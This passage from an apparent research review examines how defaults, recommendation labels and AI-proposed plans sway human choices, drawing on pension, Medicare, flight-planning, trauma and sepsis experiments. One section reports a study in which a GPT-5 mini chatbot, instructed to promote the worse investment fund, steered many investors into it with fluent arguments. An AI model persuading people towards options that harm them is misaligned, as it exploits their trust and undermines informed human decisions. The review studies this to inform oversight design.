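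Students who worked at their own pace insured an average of 2.07 kinds of loss when the default was no insurance and 2.57 when it was full insurance. The difference came mainly from students who kept exactly what the default offered. Two other groups had to stay on the screen for 45 seconds. They insured 2.33 and 2.26 kinds, so the default effect disappeared. Students who set their own pace had spent about 16 seconds on a decision, and ten seconds or less in nearly half of all cases.

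The compulsory wait removed only the reward for finishing quickly. Any advice implied by the default, or sense of ownership over it, stayed the same, so mental effort is the most likely explanation for the original effect. The published version, *Defaults and cognitive effort* (2023), also reports that students who took longer were more likely to change the default. That correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because changing the setting takes time.

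White and colleagues tested how time pressure changes the effect of defaults. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus and decided whether to give it to charity, with either "donate" or "don't donate" as the default. Some had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked. Across 2,359 decisions pooled from their experiments, 78% of people under the two-second limit donated when donating was the default and 33% when it wasn't, a gap of 45 points. Without a limit, the figures were 61% and 51%, a gap of 10 points.

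Not all of those 45 points show people accepting the default. In one of the experiments, participants with the two-second limit took two seconds on average with hardly any variation, so many probably ran out of time before they could click. When time ran out, the page moved on with the preset answer. This was in effect a countdown default, which recorded a decision for people who may not have made one. White and colleagues doubt this explanation, because hurried participants did not report feeling less able to respond.

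White and colleagues' preregistered experiment, with 637 Americans, also varied whether participants knew about the time limit. Among participants given two seconds, the default shifted choices by 65 points when they didn't know about the limit and 46 points when they did. The researchers suggest that a visible limit puts people on guard against being steered. If so, a countdown that the manager can see should distort her choice less than one hidden in the settings, though a 46-point gap is still large.

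Lack of time cannot fully explain why people keep defaults. Two earlier studies found no link between decision time and the strength of a default. White and colleagues reply that the decisions in those studies took from about twenty seconds to five minutes, so nobody was in a hurry. But new employees have weeks or months to join a pension plan, and the default still changed participation by 36 percentage points. People with plenty of time can put off a decision indefinitely, and the default stays in place until they decide.

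Accepting a default to save effort can be reasonable. In *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024), laboratory participants handled two tasks at once. High-quality defaults improved the decisions they targeted and also had substantial indirect benefits, which suggests that participants used the attention they saved elsewhere. Similarly, a good preselected option on a routine migration could leave a manager with many approvals more time for an unusual one. The benefit depends on the quality of the defaults, and a manager who has stopped reading them will be slow to notice when that quality drops.

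### Whether the effect survives correction for publication bias

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so averages of published studies tend to overstate effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data for this with trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many results are missing by assuming that results scatter evenly around the average. The method added eight missing studies on the side of larger effects, which raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. The researchers suggest these studies are missing because people don't write up further replications of a widely accepted effect. A second test found no significant sign of missing studies.

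These checks give only weak reassurance. Trim-and-fill treats an uneven scatter as a sign of missing studies, but default studies differ so much in subject and design that the scatter may be uneven for other reasons. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because the second test is unreliable when studies vary this much.

Research on nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or prices, has held up much less well. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 publications and found an average effect of about *d* = 0.43, with larger effects for techniques that rearrange the options, including defaults. In reply, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how strongly journals favour positive results,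 and the average fell to 0.04.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The published nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while the nudge units' raised it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to selective publication.

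Neither correction establishes how well defaults work. Maier and colleagues averaged over techniques as different as reminders, information labels and preset options, so one of them could have a real effect even if the average is near zero. The nudge units mostly tested changes to letters, emails and other messages.

The evidence for defaults probably holds up better than the evidence for other nudges. Defaults have a larger average effect, their effects were not detectably smaller in studies with more than a thousand participants, and the pension result comes from company records rather than a small sample of volunteers. But 27 points is probably too high for someone who has time to think and can easily change the form. White and colleagues included their own pilot studies when they pooled their results, which removes one source of selective reporting, and found a difference of 10 points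 among unhurried participants. For a manager who reads three migration plans at her own pace, 10 points is a better starting guess than 27, although a ten-cent donation is a poor model for a decision about a company's database.

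## Experiments on a recommendation with nothing preselected

A preselected option conveys the presenter's advice and also spares people the effort of choosing. Several research groups have measured the effect of advice alone, in settings where people learn which option someone prefers but must still pick one themselves. The older studies concern doctors, who often describe two treatments, say which they favour and leave the decision to the patient.

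### Doctors who name a favourite

In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers a web questionnaire with hypothetical treatment decisions. In every scenario, one choice was obviously better for the patient's health, and the physician recommended it, recommended against it, or gave no recommendation. The recommendations significantly changed what people chose. Because the better choice was obvious, differences in taste cannot easily explain a move away from it. A later randomised study, *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, summarises earlier research as showing that recommendations can lead patients to take a treatment that is less promising for them.

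Other researchers studied a decision that depended on the patient's own preferences. They asked 203 inpatients, 102 with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis, to imagine choosing between two drugs. Each patient first said which drug they preferred. The researchers then presented a fictitious clinician's recommendation for the other drug and asked for a final choice. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the recommended drug. Patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept their first choice.

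These shares probably overstate the effect of the advice somewhat. The baseline was each patient's own first answer, so patients who would have changed their answer without advice count as followers. The lower satisfaction is also hard to interpret, since people who were unsure from the start may have been more likely to switch and less happy with any outcome.

Real treatment decisions show a similar pattern. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on research by Peter Ubel, one of Gurmankin's co-authors, into men facing a possible diagnosis of prostate cancer. Before the appointment, 44 men leaned towards active surveillance, which means monitoring the tumour without treating it yet. Of these, 55% had active treatment, compared with 46% of the 119 men who had no leaning. Ubel concluded that the doctors' recommendations strongly influenced the men's treatment and that the men's own leanings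 did not.

Nobody randomised those recommendations, so part of the pattern may reflect good medical reasons for treating some men. *The impact of a physician's recommendation* describes a study by Scherr and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about prostate cancer, possibly from the same patients. Doctors in that study based their recommendations mainly on age and tissue findings, so the advice contained information the men lacked but did not reflect their personal attitudes.

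Telling people that they are free to choose may not offset the influence of a recommendation. In the randomised trial *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, stating the clinician's favoured treatment steered patients towards it. Saying explicitly that there was a choice and that the patient's views mattered had a small effect on how much room patients felt they had to take part, which is a separate outcome from the treatment they chose.

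### A label on drug insurance plans

Most of these patients heard a doctor's advice about an imaginary decision, but a field trial in California tested an on-screen label on a real purchase. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covers prescription drugs through private plans, and members can change plan once a year. In late 2016, researchers working with a large physician group invited 29,451 of its patients to join a trial of an online tool for comparing 22 plans. They randomly assigned the 1,185 who enrolled to one of three groups.

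The control group received links to public resources, such as Medicare's own plan finder. The other two groups each received a version of the tool, which imported their prescriptions from their medical records and showed each plan's estimated total cost and official star rating. An algorithm combined cost and stars into an "expert score", and both versions listed the plans by that score. Only one version showed the score and highlighted the top three plans as "recommended for you". Both versions marked the person's current plan.

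This design isolates the effect of advice unusually well. The score used only the two figures already on the screen, so the label and score added no facts about the plans, only a judgement about how to weigh those figures. Because the order was identical, the label's effect can also be separated from that of list position.

Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, a paper they revised in 2022, estimated the following results.

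| Outcome | No tool | Tool without label | Tool with label and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plan | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Ended up in one of the three top-scoring plans | 39% | 44–45% | 44–45% |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | 45% | 47% |

The label and score raised switching by seven points over the same tool without them, a difference significant only at the 10% level. These figures include roughly one in five participants who never opened the tool. Among people who used it, the labelled version raised switching by 10 points over the control group. That matches the 38% given in *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a brief that two of the researchers wrote for SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute.

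As this report defines the label effect, however, it was about one point at most, because people chose the top three plans almost equally often with and without the label. Many people were already in one of those plans before the trial, which left less room for movement, and the estimates are noisy. Bundorf and colleagues also report that people whose own plan scored low moved more strongly towards high-scoring plans. The label probably persuaded some people to leave their current plan, but the trial provides little evidence that it determined which plan they switched to.

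The labelled group also saved more, though the amount is uncertain. Expected costs fell by $112 in the control group and by a further $94 in the group with labels. The extra saving with the unlabelled tool was about half as large, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. They define the outcome as a monthly cost, but they also report that people who switched with the labelled tool saved $595. That is hard to believe as a monthly figure when the average premium was $66 a month, so these amounts are probably yearly. The SIEPR brief gives savings of $71 a month with the label and $18 without, which would be far larger over a year.

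In the control group, 75% of people spent more than an hour choosing a plan, and the share was eight points higher in the labelled group. People with the labelled version also used the tool more intensively than people with the unlabelled one. These results run against the worry that advice makes people check less, but they may not hold for people who wouldn't volunteer for a trial about choosing insurance. Even the control group switched plans nearly three times as often as Medicare members nationally.

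Those volunteers were also wealthier, younger and more used to online services than the people who ignored the invitation. Bundorf and colleagues used machine learning to predict who would respond most to the tool, and found that these people were the least likely to sign up. Among those who did sign up, the people who used the tool would have been 17 percentage points more likely to switch even without it than those who never used it. An optional adviser thus mostly reaches people who need it less. A label built into a product that everyone uses would also reach the people it influences most, whether the advice is good or bad.

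### Badges that match or contradict a preference

The Medicare label came with visible costs and ratings, while a shopping badge often gives no reason for the recommendation. Luo, Kumar and Yazdanmehr (2026), in *AI Nudging and Decision Quality*, compared two badges in a randomised experiment with 837 American college students who had shopped online. "Amazon's Choice" represented a recommendation from an AI system, and "Best Seller" represented one made without AI. The students saw the badges as differing in transparency, and this affected their confidence in the product they chose. Perceived transparency affected confidence significantly more when the badge matched the student's own preference.

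Luo and colleagues measured confidence and compared one badge with another, so their results do not show how often a badge changes what people buy, and a shopper can be confident in a poor choice. If the pattern carries over to AI planners, explaining why a plan has the label would mainly reassure managers who already favoured that plan. It would do less for managers who preferred another plan after their own reading, although they most need to know where the label came from.

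### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

In the Medicare trial, the algorithm applied the same formula to every plan and was not used to sell any of them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested advice from a chatbot assigned to favour one option. In their online experiment, each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that followed the same fictitious share index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

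For a given investment, one fund is better whatever the index does. Before any market movement, an investor who puts in 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in fund B. An investor who puts in 45 keeps 39.1 in fund A and 37.8 in fund B. Fund A is better below about 67 units, and fund B is better above that. Attitudes to risk don't affect which fund is better, so the researchers could classify every choice as right or wrong.

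The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI. The researchers told it to promote one of two funds, chosen at random. They gave it the investment amount and the fees, but no arguments to use. The investor had to send at least one message and then pick a fund, with neither preselected. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time, so it could give good advice.

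Some investors got no advice. Others used a chatbot with neutral branding or one that appeared to come from their bank. Others chatted with a person who earned a bonus if the investor picked a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% | 53 points |
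| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Lay person | 80% | 49% | 31 points |
| Professional adviser | 82% | 38% | 44 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one. The professionals came closer to the chatbot than the lay advisers did, but that comparison is less precise because only 200 investors dealt with professionals.

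Disclosing a conflict of interest made no detectable difference. Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which fund triggered it. People who get a vague warning have a reason to be suspicious but don't know which way to correct, so a message that named the profitable fund might have worked better. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on shopping conversations by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, in which explicit disclosure of sponsorship did not significantly reduce the influence of persuasive chatbots.

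Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse fund. They rated it 3.75 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better fund. User ratings would therefore give an organisation little help in finding bad recommendations.

The experiment is limited as evidence about labels because the chatbots also argued for the fund they recommended. They mentioned the fees in about 91% of conversations, so the effect combines a recommendation with reasons that sounded relevant. The stakes were also tiny, since an investor who put everything into the worse fund lost about six pence, given the index's average growth. People might check more carefully when choosing a pension fund or a way to move a company's records.

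### Recommendations and preselection compared

None of these experiments separates the effect of a label from that of a preselection, which would require showing the same options with a label, with a preselection and with neither. The Medicare trial comes closest, because everyone already had a plan that stayed in force by default, and about 64% of people in the labelled group still kept theirs. But the researchers did not vary which plan was in place, so they could not measure the strength of the default.

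Comparing effect sizes across studies is also risky. The average default experiment shows a gap of 27 points between opposite defaults, while the neutral chatbot produced a gap of 53 points between promoting one fund and promoting the other. This doesn't show that a recommendation is twice as strong as a preselection, because the chatbot gave reasons and the default studies mostly didn't. The Medicare label, which gave a score but no argument, barely changed how often people ended up in the marked plans.

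The doctor studies at least show that advice can change choices when nothing is preselected, so replacing a pre-ticked plan with a bare label does not remove the influence. The Medicare result suggests that a recommendation would have a small effect on a manager who has the facts about three migration plans and takes time to read them. The fund experiment suggests a much larger effect if she can't easily judge the plans and the agent explains its preference fluently. The second case is more relevant because an AI agent usually writes both the label and the explanation.

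### When a label helps and when it harms

The fund experiment can be used to estimate how reliable an adviser must be before its advice improves choices. Greubel and colleagues also split the investors by amount invested. Those who put in 67 units or more did well without advice, while those who put in less did worse than chance, perhaps because many of them chose the lower percentage fee. The last column shows how often the neutral chatbot would have to promote the better fund for each group to do as well as it did without advice, if people kept responding to the chatbot in the same way.

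| Investors | Correct alone | Correct when the chatbot promoted the better fund | Correct when it promoted the worse fund | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 87% | 34% | 55% |
| Invested 67 or more | 88% | 95% | 48% | 84% |
| Invested 66 or less | 28% | 74% | 16% | 21% |

Even a mediocre adviser helps people who choose badly on their own. Skilled investors, however, had little protection against wrong advice. Nearly nine in ten of them picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when the chatbot promoted the other one. Correct advice raised that share by only seven points and wrong advice lowered it by 39, so an adviser must be right about 84% of the time to avoid harming them overall.

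A label also helps most when the options differ a lot in quality and the chooser can't easily see the difference. Investors found the better fund more often when its advantage was larger, so they needed less help in those cases. Medicare plans differ in many ways that are hard to compare, and members may not notice that their current plan has become expensive. People who switched with the labelled tool cut their expected costs by hundreds of dollars. Even a crude label is worth following if it identifies such a difference.

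Labels do more harm when the best option depends on preferences that the adviser can't see. The Medicare score ignored how much risk a person was willing to bear and which insurers they trusted. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024) estimated from the trial that advice changed how people valued the plans' features. People who took in the advice were willing to pay 14% less for the most popular brand and 37% less for an extra star in a plan's rating than people who had only the information. Some of them may have corrected a mistake, such as overpaying for a familiar name, and others may have given up something they cared about. The estimates can't distinguish the two and rely on a model of how people choose.

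Bundorf and colleagues see a risk that such tools change what people want as well as what they know. In the migration example, the agent can judge which plan has the shortest interruption, but it may not know that the finance department closes its books on the chosen weekend. If the manager adopts the agent's view of what matters most along with its recommendation, she may not consider the closing date, which only she knows.

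Advisers may also recommend something they would not choose themselves. Researchers randomly assigned American primary care physicians either to choose a treatment as if they were the patient or to recommend one to a patient. In a scenario about bird flu, 62.9% of the physicians deciding for themselves chose the option with more deaths, compared with 48.5% of those advising a patient. A patient who took "I recommend this" to mean "this is what I would do" would often have been wrong. Similarly, when an AI agent labels a plan "recommended", the manager cannot tell from the label whether the agent ranked the plans by cost, by risk or by what it expected her to accept.

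## Experiments in which a machine proposes the plans

In the experiments above, algorithms recommended insurance plans and share funds that already existed. An AI planner writes the options as well as the label, so the approver also has to judge whether the plan is sound. Since the early 1990s, researchers have put professionals, mostly pilots and doctors, in this position. In several of these experiments, the machine's proposal was sometimes wrong, so the researchers could see who noticed.

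### Pilots and the computer's detour

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each of four simulated cases, the pilot had just taken off and had to decide how to respond to bad weather ahead.

Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning system. Ten pilots drew their own detours on a map, point by point, while the computer worked out fuel, altitude and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and as soon as the case opened, the computer also displayed a detour calculated to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain. According to the instructions, the pilot could accept this detour, keep the original route or develop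 his own.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group took the route in question.

| Case | Route the computer proposed | Drew their own | Could ask the computer | Saw its route at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reasonable route passing close to the north of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Any route north of the storm, the faster side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | A poor route east, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
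| 4 | A route north of the storm, slightly faster than the south | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues designed the third case to expose a weakness in the computer, which treated weather forecasts as certain. The computer's route passed between two large thunderstorm cells in Texas that could easily have grown together. Four of the ten pilots shown this route from the start accepted it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a manuscript about the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim for a difference of three pilots, which chance could easily have produced (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.30).

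The first case provides firmer evidence that the design changed what pilots did, and it suggests why. Only two of the pilots who drew their own route ended up with the computer's, compared with nine in each of the other groups. To draw a northern detour, pilots had to zoom in on the point where the route could turn south, and this showed them how close the turn came to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose to stay further north. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine. All these routes were acceptable in this case, but pilots who received a complete plan never worked through the decision that would have made them ask whether the forecast might be wrong.

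The pilots who accepted the poor route in the third case had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten who saw the computer's route from the start worked out detours in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them found the better western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then returned to the computer's eastern route because they had no other candidate. The computer had calculated that route to avoid forecast turbulence, so it was bound to do better on that criterion. One pilot who chose it said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

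A manager could make the same mistake with the migration plans. She might reject the weekend plan because it shuts down the service for a night, then settle on the tagged replication plan without looking for its weaknesses. Her decision would be hard to classify as either a real choice or rubber-stamping, because she would have compared the plans but tested only the untagged one.

Pilots without the computer's suggestions also made mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot working without suggestions drew a detour around the whole storm system that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. The computer's suggestions prevented this kind of waste, but they also gave the computer's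 own oversight more influence.

Layton and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a design in which the computer shows the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot chooses between them. They hoped that having to choose would make the pilot look at the critical weather data. They also warned that the pilot might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better alternative, or fail to notice that one of the computer's routes was poor.

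### Describing the situation or giving a command

A machine can also help without proposing a plan. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two kinds of cockpit display. A status display describes the aircraft's condition, and a command display shows the pilot what to do about it. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft.

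Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than pilots without one. The gap was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A wrong status report can also mislead a pilot, but he still has to work out the response himself, so he may notice that something does not fit. In the migration, a report that staff change hundreds of customer records every hour would be like a status display. The tag on the replication plan is closer to a command, although the manager can ignore it. The experiment suggests that a mistaken report would do her less harm than a mistaken tag, but with nine pilots in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

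### Recommendations in a trauma room

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a related contrast with medical staff who treat severe injuries. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and critical care specialists, including one nurse practitioner, from six American hospital systems. Each participant listened to 12 simulated cases based on injured children treated at one hospital, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. They had the length of the recording, about 90 seconds on average, plus another 30 seconds to decide.

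In three cases, the participants had no AI support. In three others, a display summarised the patient's information as the recording played and flagged abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. Of the 12 recommendations prepared for each participant, nine were right and three were wrong. The participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

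The researchers analyzed 816 decisions after excluding one person who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no AI support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which could be chance. The difference between information alone and information with a recommendation was also not significant. The experiment therefore shows that the combination helped, but not that the recommendation was responsible.

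Another reason for doubt is that in about a third of the decisions with a recommendation (134 of 408), the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. The table shows what happened when a recommendation contradicted an answer the participant had already given.

| Recommendation | Answer already given | Switched to the recommendation | Kept the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 51 |
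| Wrong | Right | 2 | 29 |

The 15 corrected answers make up less than 4% of the 408 decisions, but the overall gain over unaided decisions was around ten percentage points. Participants without AI support were right about 55% of the time, and those with recommendations 64% to 68% of the time. Final answers that people chose while the recording was still playing were also more accurate in the cases with a recommendation, at 64% compared with 55% for the information display alone. The two displays looked the same until the recording ended, so something other than the recommendation, perhaps chance, probably contributed to the benefit.

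Mastrianni and colleagues detected no effect of the recommendation's correctness on accuracy. This is only partly reassuring, because participants who had already committed to an answer tended to keep it whatever the recommendation. They kept 29 right answers after a wrong recommendation, but also 51 wrong answers after a correct one. Only twelve people answered for the first time after seeing a wrong recommendation, and six of them were right.

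In the flight-planning experiment, pilots saw the computer's route before forming a view, while most of the trauma staff had already answered when the recommendation appeared. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the order matters, but they suggest that a tag would work more as a check and less as a starting point if the manager saw it only after picking a plan herself.

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and several of these said a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think. Twelve ignored the recommendations. Some participants worried that overriding the system could cause distrust within the team or count against them in a lawsuit, and one surgical resident thought a junior doctor might be more afraid to go against it. A manager whose company logs every rejected recommendation has a similar reason to accept the tagged plan,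 whatever she thinks of it.

Leaving out the recommendation may not satisfy users either. The researchers surveyed 19 physicians before designing the displays, and 17 wanted the system to state the recommended treatment. In a later interview about the designs, one physician said a "medium risk" reading would leave them asking "is it recommended, or is it not?"

### One treatment, several treatments, or treatments to avoid

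The trauma staff answered yes or no to each treatment, so they had no plans to compare. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave doctors a set of plans, much as Layton and colleagues had proposed for pilots. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors in intensive care have to decide how much fluid to give the patient and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

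The AI system in the experiment finds 100 earlier cases that resemble the patient's. It groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment the patients received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data, its recommendations looked better overall than the treatments doctors had chosen. That advantage disappeared in some complex cases where doctors had most reason to want help, such as those of patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

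Sivaraman and colleagues therefore tested it on six complex cases based on real patients. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each treated four to six of these simulated patients, choosing among 14 to 16 possible treatments for the next four hours. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's advice had already rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The one to four treatments with the highest rating in each case counted as optimal.

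The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice and withheld it in one randomly chosen case to get unaided decisions for comparison. The last column of the table gives estimates of how often a physician who always followed the advice would have made an optimal choice.

| Advice | What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal if always followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The case only | 47.1% | – |
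| Recommended Treatment | The one treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | Two or three treatments with low estimated risk | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three treatments with the highest estimated risk | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice produced decisions significantly different from unaided ones. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (*p* = 0.077). It was significantly better than Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08) but not than Options to Consider (*p* = 0.14).

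The significant result is weaker in the analysis the researchers had preregistered, which used the full seven-point ratings. In that analysis, the odds ratio between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid falls to 1.46, with *p* = 0.049. The researchers replaced it with the share of optimal choices because that is easier to interpret. A secondary analysis with a looser standard, "good enough" treatments, found the single recommendation significantly better than no advice after adjusting for the quality of the advice. It was one of several such analyses, so its result is only suggestive.

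The physicians, most of whom worked at university hospitals, decided on written cases in a median of 106 seconds. Expert ratings are also only a stand-in for whether patients would have survived. Still, the result surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for physicians' own reasoning.

### Advice adaptation

Sivaraman and colleagues stress that physicians with the single recommendation made far more optimal choices than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. But these physicians chose the recommended treatment only 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, so the advice shifted about 19 in every 100 decisions to that treatment. If those 19 had been a random selection, the share of optimal choices would have fallen from 47% to about 44%. The actual share was 56%, higher than physicians would average by always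 following the advice or always ignoring it. If this isn't chance, the advice must have improved some decisions where the physician didn't follow it.

The researchers call it *advice adaptation* when a physician moves her plan towards the recommendation without fully accepting it. To measure this, they placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one axis and vasopressors along the other. A treatment was "adjacent" if it matched the recommended one on one axis and differed by a single step on the other. For example, if the system recommends stopping both, then stopping fluids but giving one vasopressor is adjacent.

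When the recommendation was good, the share of physicians choosing an adjacent treatment fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it, presumably because many switched to the recommended treatment. When the recommendation was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this increase alone was not significant (*p* = 0.09). The difference between the two changes was highly significant. In the cases with poor advice, adjacent treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away.

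Physicians tended to accept the system's recommendation on fluids but change its recommendation on vasopressors. In one case, the share who avoided fluids and added a vasopressor rose by 18 percentage points, although the system had recommended a different combination. In another, the share who gave fluid first and started a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond rose by 24 percentage points. The system could not have recommended that plan because none of its 12 combinations was conditional.

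The physicians' own accounts fit the idea that a conflicting recommendation made them reconsider. Those who received the single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had given them an initial plan and had prompted them to second-guess their own. Of the 158 participants who wrote comments, seven said the advice made them think harder about the case, and five of those seven had received the single recommendation. One felt as if somebody was watching and judging the decision. So few comments are weak evidence, however, and people often misjudge what influenced them.

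On a treatment grid, a wrong recommendation can be right beside the best treatment, so adapting a plan towards it can help even when adopting it would not. The earlier example of an unbiased manager left this out, because a wrong tag there gave no information about which of the remaining plans was best. How often a wrong recommendation is close to the best treatment depends on the problem, and this experiment used six cases. The researchers added the analysis of adjacent treatments after collecting the data, to explain their main result. Their explanation is plausible but needs testing on new cases.

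A manager choosing among three migration plans has less room to adapt than the physicians, who could pick any of 14 to 16 treatments, whatever the AI had recommended. Her dialog contains only the agent's plans. To keep the replication plan but rehearse the switch on a copy first, she would have to type that into an "Other" field, if there is one. If the log records only whether she accepted the tagged plan, this improvement will appear as a rejection.

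### Why the unmarked list did not make physicians more critical

Physicians given the Options to Consider list showed little sign of adapting it. They chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, while unaided physicians did so 15.6% of the time. The list seems to be the design that safety proposals favour, since it offers several plans, marks none as recommended and leaves the choice to a person.

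The increase did not depend significantly on whether the list was good. The share choosing a listed treatment rose from 29.7% without advice to 57.2% with it in cases with good lists, and from 1.8% to 17.8% in cases with poor lists. In cases with poor lists, the share choosing an adjacent treatment hardly changed (42.1% without advice and 38.2% with it), whereas it had risen among physicians given a poor single recommendation.

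Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to the effort of interpreting the advice. A physician with one recommendation only has to compare it with her own view of the patient. With two or three conflicting suggestions, she also has to work out why the system proposed them all, which takes attention away from the patient. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one participant wrote. Six participants expressed this kind of confusion or discomfort, five of them in the Options to Consider group.

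The list may also have turned an open question into a multiple-choice one. A physician who picks the most sensible of three suggestions has compared them and may feel that she has used her judgement, even if all three are poor. Layton and colleagues raised this concern when they warned that pilots might fixate on the options the computer proposed. The sepsis experiment did not test this explanation against the one about effort.

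The effects of the list and the single recommendation differed less than it first appears. Physicians with the single recommendation also adopted it about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. The list raised agreement by 23 points and the single recommendation by 19, but a list of two or three treatments covers more of the grid, so more decisions will match it even if it has no influence. It also leaves fewer adjacent treatments to move to. The experiment does show that removing the mark and adding alternatives did not make physicians more critical of what the AI proposed.

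The system used the label "Options to Avoid" to warn physicians against some treatments. In these cases, the warnings changed decisions mainly when they were wrong. Sensible warnings made almost no difference, because physicians rarely chose those treatments anyway (5.2% without the warning, 5.0% with it). When the system warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Many participants also disliked the warnings, and 23 wrote that they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

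### The comparison that is missing

Physicians in the Recommended Treatment group saw one treatment alone. Those in the Options to Consider group saw the same treatment beside one or two others, with nothing to show that the AI ranked it first. The groups therefore differed both in the number of plans they saw and in whether the AI singled one out. No group saw the list with the top treatment marked, so the experiment cannot separate these two differences or measure the effect of a label.

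The other experiments also didn't show people the same set of AI-written plans with and without one marked as recommended. Layton and colleagues varied whether a route appeared before the pilot had asked for one. Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the display described a condition or gave a command. Mastrianni and colleagues showed the same information with and without a recommendation, but for yes-or-no decisions. The Medicare trial did isolate the effect of a label and score, but private insurers had designed the plans.

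The two explanations for the sepsis result imply different effects of marking a plan as recommended. If the single recommendation worked better because it was simple, marking one of three plans might restore some of that simplicity and give the approver a clear proposal to test against her own view. If it worked better because no other plans were on the screen, a mark would not help and might lead approvers to accept the marked plan uncritically. An experiment that kept the plans fixed and changed only the mark could distinguish the two explanations, particularly if some of the marked plans were bad.

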